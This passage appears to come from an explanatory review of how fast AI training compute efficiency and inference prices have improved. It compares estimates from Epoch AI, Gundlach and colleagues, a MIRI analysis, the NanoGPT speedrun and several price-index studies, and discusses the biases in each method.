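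Gundlach and colleagues compare their 6,930-fold gain with Epoch AI's 22,000-fold gain and suggest that the roughly threefold gap could come from data, tokenisation or many small inventions. This comparison understates the gap, because their figure covers eleven years and Epoch AI's covers only nine. At a steady 2.23 times a year, their gain over nine years would be about 1,400-fold, and the gap would be sixteenfold. The yearly rates are easier to compare. Epoch AI's central estimate is 2.7 times a year and Gundlach and colleagues' is 2.2, which is a small difference given the uncertainty in both.

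The studies differ more clearly in their estimates of the gain from the transformer. Epoch AI estimated a gain of 7.2 times, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7, for a training run of 10^25 FLOP. Its estimate at 10^22 FLOP was nearly the same, at 6.6 times, but the equation behind both figures lowers the loss of every transformer by the same percentage, so the estimates could not have reflected an advantage that grew strongly with scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a gain of 846 times from LSTMs to early transformers for a run of 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

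In principle, a regression could have distinguished the two explanations, because the dataset contains large and small transformers from the same years. Epoch AI tried three equations in which the exponents could differ or change over time. These equations predicted the left-out models about as well as the chosen one did, so the published results alone can't establish which explanation is right.

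### From 10^18 FLOP to 10^23

Gundlach and colleagues ran only small experiments, training LSTMs with less than 10^17 FLOP and transformers with up to about 10^18, and then extrapolated the curves to 10^23. Most of the 6,930-fold gain therefore comes from comparing large transformers with equally capable LSTMs that nobody has built.

A small error in slope becomes a very large one over that distance. In the revised version, Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in each direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed. Their central figure for the total gain was 3,360-fold, and these changes moved it to between 485-fold and 35,860-fold. Over eleven years, that range works out to between 1.8 and 2.6 times a year. The yearly rate is much less sensitive to this error than the total is, although the test considers only one source of error.

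The statistical error in the slopes is tiny, at most 0.001. The greater risk is that the researchers trained the LSTMs badly. They began with settings from before transformers, including dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to stop it memorising a small dataset. Turning dropout off lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. There may be other large improvements that nobody has looked for, since researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs after 2018. Better training settings might make the LSTM's curve steeper and close part of the gap.

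However, the experiments may have understated the transformer's advantage, because the models trained on passages of only 128 tokens and transformers are especially good at using long ones.

Earlier work gives some independent support. In 2021, Droppo and Elibol found that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs in models of speech. But in 2022, Bansal and colleagues varied the amount of data and found little difference between several designs, including one that combined a transformer with an LSTM. The evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with compute is fairly good within the tested range, but whether it keeps growing at the same rate for another five powers of ten is a guess that only larger experiments could test.

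If it does, a fixed computing budget would limit what new algorithms can achieve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme case in which

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms raise capability only until A equals T. After that, further inventions do nothing until someone builds a larger computer. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the real-world version of this as an open question: whether AI could still improve very quickly through algorithms alone if the total amount of compute stayed the same.

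### Laboratories of unequal skill

Epoch AI's equation has another problem, which would remain even if every invention worked equally well at every scale. It gives all models published on the same date the same quality of algorithms, though some laboratories are plainly better than others. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, worked out what this does to the estimate. In the part of the equation that deals with data, the rate of progress is a ratio,

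rate = β_year / β

where β_year is the effect of a year's progress and β is the effect of a larger training set.

If the laboratories with the most data also have the best algorithms, the regression attributes some of the benefit of their algorithms to the size of their datasets. This makes β too large and the estimated rate of progress too small. If laboratories with less data have the best algorithms, perhaps because they have to economise, β is too small and the estimated rate too large. The direction of the error therefore depends on the correlation between dataset size and algorithm quality, which outsiders can't observe.

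Whitfill's rough first check suggests that the rate is too large, possibly by a factor of about nine. The regression gives a β of about 0.04, far below the values from experiments that vary the amount of data and keep the algorithm fixed. If that factor applied to the whole of Epoch AI's estimate, the compute needed for a given performance would halve only about every six years, and the yearly gain would shrink from 2.7 times to 1.1 times. Ho, whose study the objection challenges, wrote in his Epoch AI newsletter that it might be devastating.

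The factor of nine may be too large, however. Epoch AI's preferred equation has no floor under the loss, while scaling laws such as Chinchilla's do. Without a floor, the same improvement is a smaller share of the loss, which should reduce both β and β_year and may leave their ratio roughly unchanged. Epoch AI found that including a floor made little difference to the halving time. This addresses one possible explanation for the low β, but not Whitfill's main point. A better estimate would need a separate measure of how good each laboratory's methods were.

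### Better data and better algorithms

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) objects to the term "algorithmic progress", which forecasters often use for any improvement that compute does not explain, because he thinks better training data accounts for a large part of it. In his experience, few changes to the algorithms themselves have had a massive effect. The main exception he gives is the recent use of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, together with an extra stage of training before it, and both depend heavily on their datasets. He thinks better data has brought much larger gains than new optimisers and similar refinements. His argument is mostly about the three years or so before he wrote, so it overlaps only with the end of the period that the two studies cover.

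The indirect evidence for his view is reasonably strong. Developers used to train on web pages with little filtering. They now process their text heavily, generate some of it with other models, and spend billions of dollars on data. Ho finds the argument from generated text the most persuasive, because distillation and similar methods can save a lot of compute. He is less sure that data explains everything, since some studies Epoch AI has reviewed tried to leave out models trained this way and still found rapid progress.

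The essay *pretraining progress is mostly data*, on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports a more direct test. The experiment used model designs from GPT-2 to the more recent OLMo-2, and datasets from OpenWebText, a 2019 collection of pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger and more carefully filtered collection from 2025. A simple reading of the result is that better data accounted for most of the progress between 2019 and 2024, but the essay calls that reading naive. One difficulty is that OpenWebText contains only about 9 billion tokens, so UltraFineWeb offers more text as well as better text.

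The importance of data also depends on the test. A model trained on well-chosen educational pages may answer exam questions much better without predicting ordinary text much better. Epoch AI measured loss on three fixed texts, and its equation can't separate better data from better use of the same data. Epoch attributed most algorithmic progress to data efficiency, which fits Millidge's argument, but Ho warns that small changes in the fitting procedure can reverse that result. Gundlach and colleagues also measured loss, and ran no experiments on datasets. They cite a large comparison by Li and colleagues in which most common web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, though Li and colleagues claimed a tenfold gain for their own dataset. Factors of this size are too small to explain much of a 22,000-fold efficiency gain measured by loss. They could still matter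 a great deal for benchmark scores, because developers can choose data that suits the task.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes tries to clarify the terms by sorting improvements into five groups. The first is changes to the learning algorithm, where he counts the transformer and perhaps another tenfold gain since 2018. The second is methods that make long passages practical to process. A 2019 method greatly reduced the memory they need but made models somewhat worse, and later methods recovered most of the lost quality. The third is programming work that makes fuller use of each chip, which is limited because no program can use more than 100% of a chip's capacity. The fourth is data. The fifth is changes that give models new abilities and are hard to express as a reduction in compute.

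Loss per FLOP measures the first group well and most of the others badly or not at all. Byrnes concludes that Epoch AI's eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of its method. The figure describes progress at the frontier better than that suggests, since the scaling experiments give a similar yearly rate. His criticism is stronger against forecasts that treat the rate as a steady flow of new ideas, equally available to small and large developers.

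### A speed contest at fixed size

The best evidence about small models comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024. Contestants train a model with roughly 124 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, on eight Nvidia H100 chips. They all use the same training text, and the record goes to whoever reaches a loss of 3.28 fastest. Each record comes with a description of the design and the training run. The shared data and target avoid several weaknesses of the regression.

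In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach (2026) used AI systems to estimate the number of operations behind each record. He uses the contest to gauge progress on models like GPT-2 between 2019 and 2026, and finds a roughly 30-fold gain, or about 1.6 times a year. Nearly all the time saved came from doing fewer operations. Faster code and fuller use of the chips made training only about 1.1 times faster, though the contest began with software that experts had already optimised.

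At about 10^18 FLOP, the earlier scaling work implies a 155-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or 1.58 times a year. Gundlach calls the agreement between this rate and the contest's suspiciously close. The 155-fold gain includes the switch from LSTMs to transformers, which the contest leaves out because GPT-2 was already a transformer. For 2019 to 2023, the only years that both estimates cover, the earlier work predicts a 2.85-fold gain, while the contest's average rate gives 6.77-fold. Gundlach suspects that the earlier work missed some inventions and that some of the contest's winning methods help only in the contest. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, doesn't expect all the winning methods to work in larger models. In a test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the gains were similar but slightly smaller.

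To account for data, Gundlach uses Andrej Karpathy's reproductions of GPT-2. Karpathy matched the smallest version's score on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible ending to a passage, with about a tenth of the training tokens. Including that factor raises the total gain since 2019 to about 300-fold, or 2.2 times a year. But OpenAI probably repeated a small dataset many times when training GPT-2, which is wasteful, and Gundlach guesses that better text alone accounts for only a two- to fourfold gain. The newer text may also resemble the HellaSwag questions. The number of tokens OpenAI used is uncertain too, because the company never reported how many times GPT-2 went through its training data.

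## Models since 2023: training compute for a fixed capability score

Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun can compare loss because they all predict the same text. Loss is much less informative about commercial models since 2023, because predicting text is only the first stage of their training. In the next stage, post-training, developers use worked examples and reinforcement learning to improve the model at tasks such as answering questions and writing code. A model can improve a great deal at these without getting better at predicting ordinary web pages. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, heavier use of reinforcement learning, models that write out their reasoning, and more running compute for each answer all arrived within a few months of one another in 2024. Developers also train on text generated by other models, often aimed at particular tasks.

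Newer studies fix a score on an index of many benchmarks and track the training compute needed to reach it, because a measure based on pretraining loss would miss most of the gain in a model like GPT-5. OpenAI spent less compute on GPT-5's final training run than on that of GPT-4.5, released about five months earlier, because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Yet Ho and colleagues put GPT-4.5 at 2.09 on their capability scale and GPT-5 at 2.65. With their average value of 0.168 for k, GPT-4.5's recipe would have needed about 28 times as much compute to close that gap (e^(0.56/0.168)).

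### A line through three models

The most direct method is the "lines on a graph" approach. The analyst takes the models that reached a given score and have an estimate of training compute. The analyst then goes through them by release date and keeps each one that used less compute than every earlier one. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of their compute over time shows how fast the compute needed for that score falls each year.

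Aaron Scher used this method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which he wrote for the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organization that works on the dangers of advanced AI. He took compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and averages their scores on ten benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. He then drew a separate line for every fifth point on the index.

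Three models determine the line for a score of 10.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15 March 2023 | about 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Llama 2, smallest version | 18 July 2023 | about 8.4 × 10^22 |
| Phi-3-mini | 23 April 2024 | about 7.5 × 10^22 |

The training compute figures for the two small models are 6 × parameters × training tokens, which for Llama 2 is 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion. GPT-4's figure is an outside estimate. On the fitted line, training compute falls about 70-fold a year (1.85 powers of ten).

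Almost all of that fall took place in the four months between GPT-4 and Llama 2, and it is mostly due to which models happen to be in the data. GPT-4 scored 21.5 on the index, more than twice the threshold of 10. OpenAI built it to be as capable as possible, and a developer who only wanted a score of 10 would have needed far less compute. The earlier GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 8.3, but it has no compute estimate and so can't appear on any line. If GPT-4 is removed, the two remaining models show compute falling by a factor of 1.15 a year, compared with about 10 million a year if Phi-3-mini is removed instead.

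The line for a score of 60 has only two points, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released 55 days apart in 2025. The later model used about 1.3 times less compute, which extrapolates to 5.7 times less per year. Scher gave this line no weight in his average, and gave the lines for scores of 5 and 10 less weight than the remaining lines.

### Sixty times a year or sixteen

Twelve of the lines in MIRI's analysis have a slope, and Scher includes nine of them in his weighted average. On five of the nine, the training compute needed for a fixed capability score falls by a factor of 9 to 17 a year. On the other four, it falls by factors of about 26, 70, 210 and 30,000 a year. Scher averages the slopes in orders of magnitude, using subjective weights, and gets 1.76 a year, or a factor of 57, which he rounds to 60. The median of all twelve is a factor of 16 a year.

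Most of the gap between those two figures comes from the line for 45 points, which falls 30,000-fold a year. Without it, the weighted average drops from 57 to 25. That line starts with xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with an estimated training compute roughly ten times lower. The two companies had used very different amounts of compute to reach a similar score, so the steep fall doesn't mean that anyone discovered a tenfold improvement that week.

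Without Grok 3, the slope is still more than 3,000 times a year, so that model doesn't fully explain the steepness. The line covers less than seven months, so converting to a yearly rate greatly magnifies ordinary differences between companies. When Scher repeated the full analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which critics suspected of inflating the result, the weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. With only the most reliable compute estimates, the average was 47 and the median was 13. The median is the better summary because the average depends heavily on one line. The lines for 30, 35 and 40 points, which have five or six models each, also give between 16 and 26 times a year.

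As a check, Scher compared two Alibaba models. Training Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months later, took 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and did better on the benchmarks. Training compute therefore fell 11-fold, a rate of about 46-fold a year. The versions without post-training had roughly equal scores, so post-training alone doesn't explain the reduction. However, Scher chose the pair partly because both models were near the frontier of efficiency, and the newer one generated about seven times as much text to complete the tests.

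Scher's overall estimate is that the training compute needed to reach a given score falls by a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index after 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Scher expected some model to reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP by 29 September 2026, with an 80% interval of a factor of ten in each direction. A fair test of this forecast needs scores on the 2025 version of the index, because Artificial Analysis changes its mix of benchmarks over time.

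### Fitting a curve to the whole index

Ho and colleagues prefer a statistical method based on their scaling curve, C = k · log F + b, where C is a model's capability score, F is its training compute, and b measures its algorithms and data. They fix k, the value of extra compute, at 0.168 and calculate each model's b from its score and compute. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, so efficiency rose by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

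The estimate of k comes from only twelve models, four in each of three Llama families. The first two families imply gains of 5× and 4× a year, and Llama 3.1 implies 20×. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Across the three families, the 95% intervals run from 1× to 50× a year.

Another estimate of k uses every model with known training compute. It gives a yearly gain of only 2.7 times, but the method is clearly biased. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so fitting a line through all of them attributes some of the improvement from algorithms to compute. That makes k too large and the gain too small. A regression that includes release date as well as compute gives a gain of 20 times a year, with a 95% interval from 7 to 40. The effects of compute and release date are hard to separate in this regression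 because the two rose together.

In their appendix, Ho and colleagues ran a direct check much like Scher's. They sorted models into ten overlapping ranges of capability, each 0.3 units wide, and fitted a line to the record-setters in each. The training compute needed fell by factors of 2, 2, 3, 5, 10, 10, 20, 40, 300 and 400 a year, with a median of 10. The two largest come from overlapping ranges, so they may partly reflect the same models. Ho and colleagues also held compute roughly constant and measured how fast capability rose. The median was 0.4 units a year, which at their average k equals a gain of about 11 times.

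Ho and colleagues consider the direct method unreliable because it has so little data. MIRI makes the same criticism of their main method, since it depends entirely on the slopes of three Llama families. Both criticisms are fair. An error in k shifts the whole statistical estimate, but each direct line has its own error, and a median can partly cancel these errors. The medians of 10 and 16 are therefore more informative than any individual line, although they would still be wrong if most of the errors were in the same direction.

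### Why the lines may be too steep

Several of the known errors make progress look too fast. Starting from an inefficient model, such as Grok 3, makes the line too steep. Ho and colleagues give a more extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million times a year. The fivefold difference is useful to anyone who wants to match Grok 4, but it is a poor measure of how fast the most efficient developers are improving.

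Errors in the compute estimates have a similar effect, because the method always keeps the model that appears to have used the least compute. An underestimate can therefore shift the trend line for years, while most overestimates are discarded. An early version of the MIRI analysis gave a rate of progress of about 200 times a year because Epoch AI's database had wrong compute figures for a couple of models. Scher corrected the errors he found.

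Missing models can make progress look faster or slower than it was. Developers of closed models rarely publish their training compute, so many of the best models are missing from the lines. OpenAI's o1 would probably have reached Grok 3's score first, possibly with less compute. If so, leaving it out makes the line start too high and look too steep. Leaving out an efficient recent model would make the line too flat.

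The compute figure for a distilled model leaves out the compute used to train the larger model it was distilled from. Whether that omission is an error depends on the question. A company at the frontier has no stronger model to distill, so Ho and colleagues left known distilled models out of their main estimate. Including them changed the result only from 6× to 5× per year, but public information often doesn't show which models are distilled. They suspect that even OpenAI's o3 may have been partly distilled from GPT-4.5.

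Scher includes distilled models because he wants to know how fast others can catch up, a question regulators also face. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, and points out that governments would have to keep lowering any limit on training compute as efficiency improves. Eventually, developers could train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors. A thousandfold fall would take more than six years at the lowest estimate and less than two years at the highest.

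Benchmarks probably exaggerate the rate too. The Artificial Analysis index includes tasks such as using software tools, which few developers trained their models to do in 2023, so it may underrate older models. Developers may also train specifically for well-known tests. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing benchmarks that at least one leading laboratory had reported with benchmarks that none had. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, but the difference could be chance. At their average k, it is equivalent to about a factor of 2 in compute. If the whole difference had built up over two years, it would have inflated the yearly rate by about 1.4 times, so a true rate of 4 would have looked like about 6.

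The compute figures also leave out most post-training. Scher thinks it adds less than 10% for most of his models, though considerably more for Grok 4. If post-training had instead grown over two years from almost nothing to as much compute as pretraining, the true median would be about 11 times a year instead of 16. The figures don't include the compute used to run the models either, and he tested reasoning models at their highest effort setting, so some of the apparent reduction in training compute reflects longer answers.

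### The same compute, five years apart

Anson Ho makes a simpler comparison in Epoch AI's newsletter. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025, used about the same training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but scores much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. Ho uses other GPT models without reasoning training to estimate how MMLU scores rise with pretraining compute, and then how much more compute the older training methods would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b. The result is a gain in compute efficiency of 2 to 5 times a year, or roughly 30 to 3,000 times over five years.

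GPT-3 used all 175 billion of its parameters for every token. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, the newer model has 20.9 billion parameters but uses only 3.6 billion for each token, so the same number of operations could train it on almost 50 times as much text.

This comparison avoids fitting a line through models from companies with very different budgets, but it covers only one benchmark and two models. MMLU was an obvious target for developers by 2025, and gpt-oss-20b may have learned from larger OpenAI models. Both would make the gain look larger than it was, so a result of only 2 to 5 times a year is some evidence against the highest estimates.

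In February 2026, Ho's best guess was that the training compute needed for a fixed capability score, including post-training, falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. In the Epoch AI newsletter, he calls the evidence shoddy but doubts it is a coincidence that several estimation methods all show fast progress. The evidence on post-training is especially thin. Anthropic once suggested that post-training gives a gain of 3 times a year, but gave no reasoning. Davidson and colleagues (2023) estimated that individual post-training methods usually improved performance as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would, but did not say how often such methods appear.

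Ho also questions his own figure of 10 times a year, because it would imply a nearly million-fold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart. Their designs don't look different enough to explain that. Better data and the growing advantage of transformers at scale may account for some of it. Ho thinks progress may have sped up recently, in which case 10 times a year would be too high for the earlier years.

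### Evidence from 2026

Most publications since then reuse older measurements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a rate of 2 to 6 times a year, citing a 2024 study. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) pools four existing estimates, including the nine-month halving time for image recognition and the 8.4-month one for language models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, from September, lists estimates of 3, 3.5 and 10 times a year and uses 3 in its own calculations. It describes compute estimates for models since 2024 as uncertain and calls for companies to publish the real figures. It also reports that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year, though this is weak evidence about models far larger than GPT-2.

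One recent study points towards slower progress. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 on six benchmarks. They used earlier models to estimate a boundary near the top of the range of scores for each amount of pretraining compute, then checked it against later models. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of later models at or below the boundary differed from the expected share by less than 2 percentage points. On mathematical reasoning, however, the boundary kept moving up.

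If a given amount of pretraining compute became ten times as effective every year, later models should have exceeded the old boundaries on most tests, unless scores were already close to their maximum. Zhang and colleagues compare whole populations of models, whereas Scher follows the models that set records for reaching a given score with the least compute. Both results could be right, because a few developers may be improving very quickly while good results for a given amount of compute change little. The findings also suggest that the rate of progress depends on the skill, and that an index heavy in mathematics would show faster progress than one without it.

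The table compares these estimates with the earlier ones. Bracketed ranges are the intervals the studies report, except for the direct lines of Ho and colleagues, where the range covers the individual results. For Erdil and Besiroglu, 1.4 and 10 times a year correspond to halving times of 25.40 and 3.55 months.

| Estimate | Period | Method | What is held fixed | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
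| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | Direct count of operations | AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7× |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2012 to early 2020s | Regression over 124 image models | Accuracy on ImageNet | 2.5× (1.4–10×) |
| Epoch AI's 2024 study | 2012–2023 | Regression over 231 language models | Loss on three texts | 2.7× (1.8–6.4×) |
| Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Small experiments, extrapolated | Loss at frontier scale | 2.2× |
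| Gundlach | 2019–2026 | GPT-2 baseline and speedrun records | Loss, model size and data | 1.6× |
| Ho and colleagues, fitted curve | 2023–2025 | Slope from three Llama families | Capability score | 6× (1–50×) |
| Ho and colleagues, direct lines | 2023–2025 | Median of ten lines | Range of capability scores | 10× (2–400×) |
| MIRI, median | 2023–2025 | Median of twelve lines | Artificial Analysis score | 16× |
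| MIRI, weighted mean | 2023–2025 | Weighted mean of nine lines | Artificial Analysis score | about 60× |
| Epoch AI, GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b | 2020–2025 | Comparison of two models | Training compute | 2–5× |
| Epoch AI, Ho's overall guess | Recent years | Judgement from all the evidence | Capability in general | 10× (2–50×) |

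## The price of running a model at a fixed level of performance

Customers pay each time they use a model, usually by the token, and they pay more per token for text the model writes than for text they send. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index estimated that the price of output as good as GPT-3.5's fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. That is a 286-fold fall in 23 months, or about 19-fold a year, faster than most estimates of the fall in training compute.

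The two rates measure different things. Roughly,

price per task = tokens per task × operations per token × cost per operation × markup

Better chips lower the third factor and competition lowers the fourth. Better algorithms and data lower the second when they make a smaller model good enough for the job, and they can lower the first too. The formula leaves out training compute, though the seller hopes to recover its cost through the markup.

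Developers can reduce the compute needed to run a model by using more to train it. Training a small model on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends takes more compute than training a larger model to the same performance, but the small model then uses less compute for each answer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that a developer can cut running compute about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much training compute. Such a model looks like a decline in training efficiency, even though customers pay less to use it.

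### Cheaper tokens and longer answers

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. The underlying yearly rates of decline ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the benchmark and the score, with a median of about 50-fold.

A lower price per token doesn't always make an answer cheaper, however, because some models use more tokens than others to answer the same question. Suppose an older model costs $10 per million output tokens and uses 1,000 tokens to answer a question, so the answer costs one cent. If a newer reasoning model costs $1 per million but uses 10,000 tokens, its answer also costs one cent, even though the price per token is ten times lower.

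The customer may still be better off. If the old model was right 40% of the time and the new one is right 80% of the time, a correct answer costs 1.25 cents instead of 2.5, assuming the customer can recognise one. If the new model can match the old 40% with only 2,000 tokens, a customer satisfied with that accuracy now pays 0.2 cents per attempt instead of 1 cent. The price has therefore fallen tenfold per token, twofold per correct answer and fivefold per attempt at the old accuracy, but it hasn't fallen per attempt when the new model runs at its higher accuracy.

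The fivefold figure is the right one for a fixed level of performance. METR (2026) explains this using a function s(x) for each model, which gives the score the model reaches for a spending of x. The inverse function gives the spending needed to reach a chosen score, and the quantity to track is the change in that spending over time. Few evaluators publish enough data to draw the whole curve, so most studies have one or two points per model.

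### From a fivefold or tenfold fall to a threefold one

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) measures the cost of running whole benchmarks. It takes the lowest token prices for each model from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's web pages, covering April 2024 to November 2025, and multiplies them by the number of tokens the model used in Epoch AI's tests. The largest sample, for the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, has 138 prices for 93 models.

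Their regression, first released in November 2025, is

ln(cost) = β₀ + β₁ · ln(score / (1 − score)) + β₂ · t

where t is time in years. The cost of a given score falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) a year, so a β₂ of −1.67 means a 5.3-fold fall. In the main version they dropped any model that was both worse and dearer than an earlier one, because a buyer who cares only about score and price would not choose it. The table gives the yearly fall, with 90% intervals. Mock AIME consists of competition mathematics, and SWE-bench Verified of real software problems.

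| Models in the regression | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best value at their date | 5.3× (2.4–11.5) | 11.7× (5.3–25.9) | 4.7× (0.7–32.2) |
| Best value, open-weight only | 4.6× (2.2–9.6) | 4.7× (1.9–11.3) | Too few models |
| Best value, open-weight only, after removing hardware gains | 3.2× (1.5–6.8) | 3.3× (1.4–7.9) | Too few models |
| All open-weight models, after removing hardware gains | 0.85× (0.4–1.7) | 1.9× (1.0–3.6) | Too few models |

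The headline result, a 5- to 10-fold fall a year, comes from the first row and is well below Epoch AI's median of 50-fold. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the gap to having counted tokens, started at a later date and included many more models per benchmark. They found that prices fell faster for harder targets. The price of reaching the highest range of GPQA scores fell 31-fold a year, while that of the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. The software result is too uncertain to use because its interval includes the possibility of no fall.

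The next two rows are an attempt to isolate the effect of algorithms. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the hardware. The difference between the first two rows is therefore a rough measure of shrinking margins. It is a factor of 1.15 a year on GPQA and about 2.5 on AIME, and the intervals are too wide to say which is typical. Dividing out cheaper hardware leaves the figure of about 3 times a year for algorithms, which here includes better data, distillation and every other technical gain outside hardware.

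Gundlach and colleagues use a slightly too large divisor in that last step. They divide by 1.43, which assumes that hardware costs fall by 30% a year, but the estimate they cite is that performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year, which means dividing by 1.3. The correction raises their two figures to about 3.5 and 3.6, a change well within the uncertainty.

The choice of models matters much more. With all open-weight models included, the GPQA figure drops below 1, which would mean that the computing needed for a given score rose slightly. The researchers argue that many of these models were built for speed or for skills the benchmark doesn't test, which is plausible. But leaving them out means that "3 times a year" applies to a buyer who switches to the best-value model as soon as it appears. The figure also includes the savings that developers achieved through extra training.

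### The newest models cost more to run

Over the same period, the cost of running a benchmark with the best-scoring model of the day rose 3- to 18-fold a year. This can happen even as the price of a fixed score falls. If the price of running a model falls tenfold but the next small improvement in score takes a hundred times as much computation, the best result costs ten times as much. OpenAI's o3 cost about $3,000 per task on ARC-AGI at its highest setting.

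Rising spending therefore accounts for some of the progress in scores. On GPQA Diamond, the best-value models improved at a rate that would raise a score from 50% to 79% in a year. When the regression holds the cost of running the test constant, the score rises only to 66%. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that about half of the measured progress on that benchmark is associated with higher spending, and much less on the other two benchmarks. But when they limited the GPQA regression to record-setting models, controlling for cost made no difference. That sample had only seven models, so neither result is secure.

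Part of the increase probably comes from the tasks themselves. The philosopher Toby Ord argued that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs. Epoch AI's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, accepts this point and adds that harder tasks often need more steps however good the model is.

There is some evidence that models are also improving at low cost, which makes the high cost of record results less important. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, estimated the length of task that models can complete when their cost is capped at a fraction of a human's, from 1/4 down to 1/32. Even under tight caps, that length doubled about every three months.

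### A price index for the whole market

The price of the cheapest model that reaches a given level of performance shows the least a buyer could pay for it. Statistical agencies need a broader measure, and they commonly use a matched-model index, which compares each product's price with its own price a month earlier. This method works badly for AI because companies rarely cut the price of an existing model. They usually release a better one at a similar price, which the index doesn't count as a price fall.

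Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, adjusts for this with a hedonic index, which uses a regression to separate price from quality:

ln(price) = α + β · capability + δ_t

Here δ_t is the change common to all models in month t, after adjusting for each model's capability. The data include 21,024 posted prices, and the capability scores come from a statistical fit to many benchmarks, much like the ECI. From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell 7% a year and the hedonic index fell 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59% for the hedonic index. The average posted price rose slightly, so the whole decline came from better models.

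A 40% fall in price a year is a factor of only 1.7. Other reasonable ways to handle errors in the capability scores, and to choose the benchmarks that anchor the scale, give factors between 1.4 and 2.4, all far below the 5 to 10 that *The Price of Progress* reports.

One reason is that the index gives a model that hardly anyone uses the same weight as a popular one. For 56 models with usage records from 2025, Zhu found that prices fell sevenfold a year without weights and about 22-fold when weighted by tokens used. But this can't be the full explanation, because the lowest price among models above the median capability of January 2025 fell only 1.6-fold a year. The dates may also matter, since half of the index's decline came in two months, February and September 2025, and it didn't fall at all from January to July 2026. Price declines may have slowed, but such an uneven series is poor evidence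 of that.

The capability scale is another weak point. Six of the ten anchor benchmarks showed signs consistent with models having trained on the questions. Removing those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but cut the estimated price decline to a factor of about 1.4 or 1.5 a year under every treatment of error. A price index depends on how far apart the models are on the scale, which can change even when their ranking doesn't.

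Determining whether a completed task got cheaper is even harder. The August 2026 version of *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) claimed in its abstract that reasoning models had left buyers' prices stagnant even as tokens got cheaper. Zhu withdrew the per-task result in the November revision, where the estimates change sign depending on the length of the regression window.

| Regression window | Months covered | Yearly change in price per task | 95% interval |
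|---|---|---|---|
| All months together | April 2025 to July 2026 | +36% | −46% to +326% |
| 7 months | September 2025 to July 2026 | +120% | −15% to +475% |
| 13 months | March 2026 to July 2026 | −38% | −77% to +86% |

A rolling window gives no result until it is full, so results for the longest window cover only the last few months, and some of the disagreement may simply reflect different dates. The larger problem is that Artificial Analysis measured token counts only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply them to every earlier month. The revised paper treats it as established that capability-adjusted prices per token fell faster than a matched-model index shows. It does not claim that the price of a completed task rose or fell.

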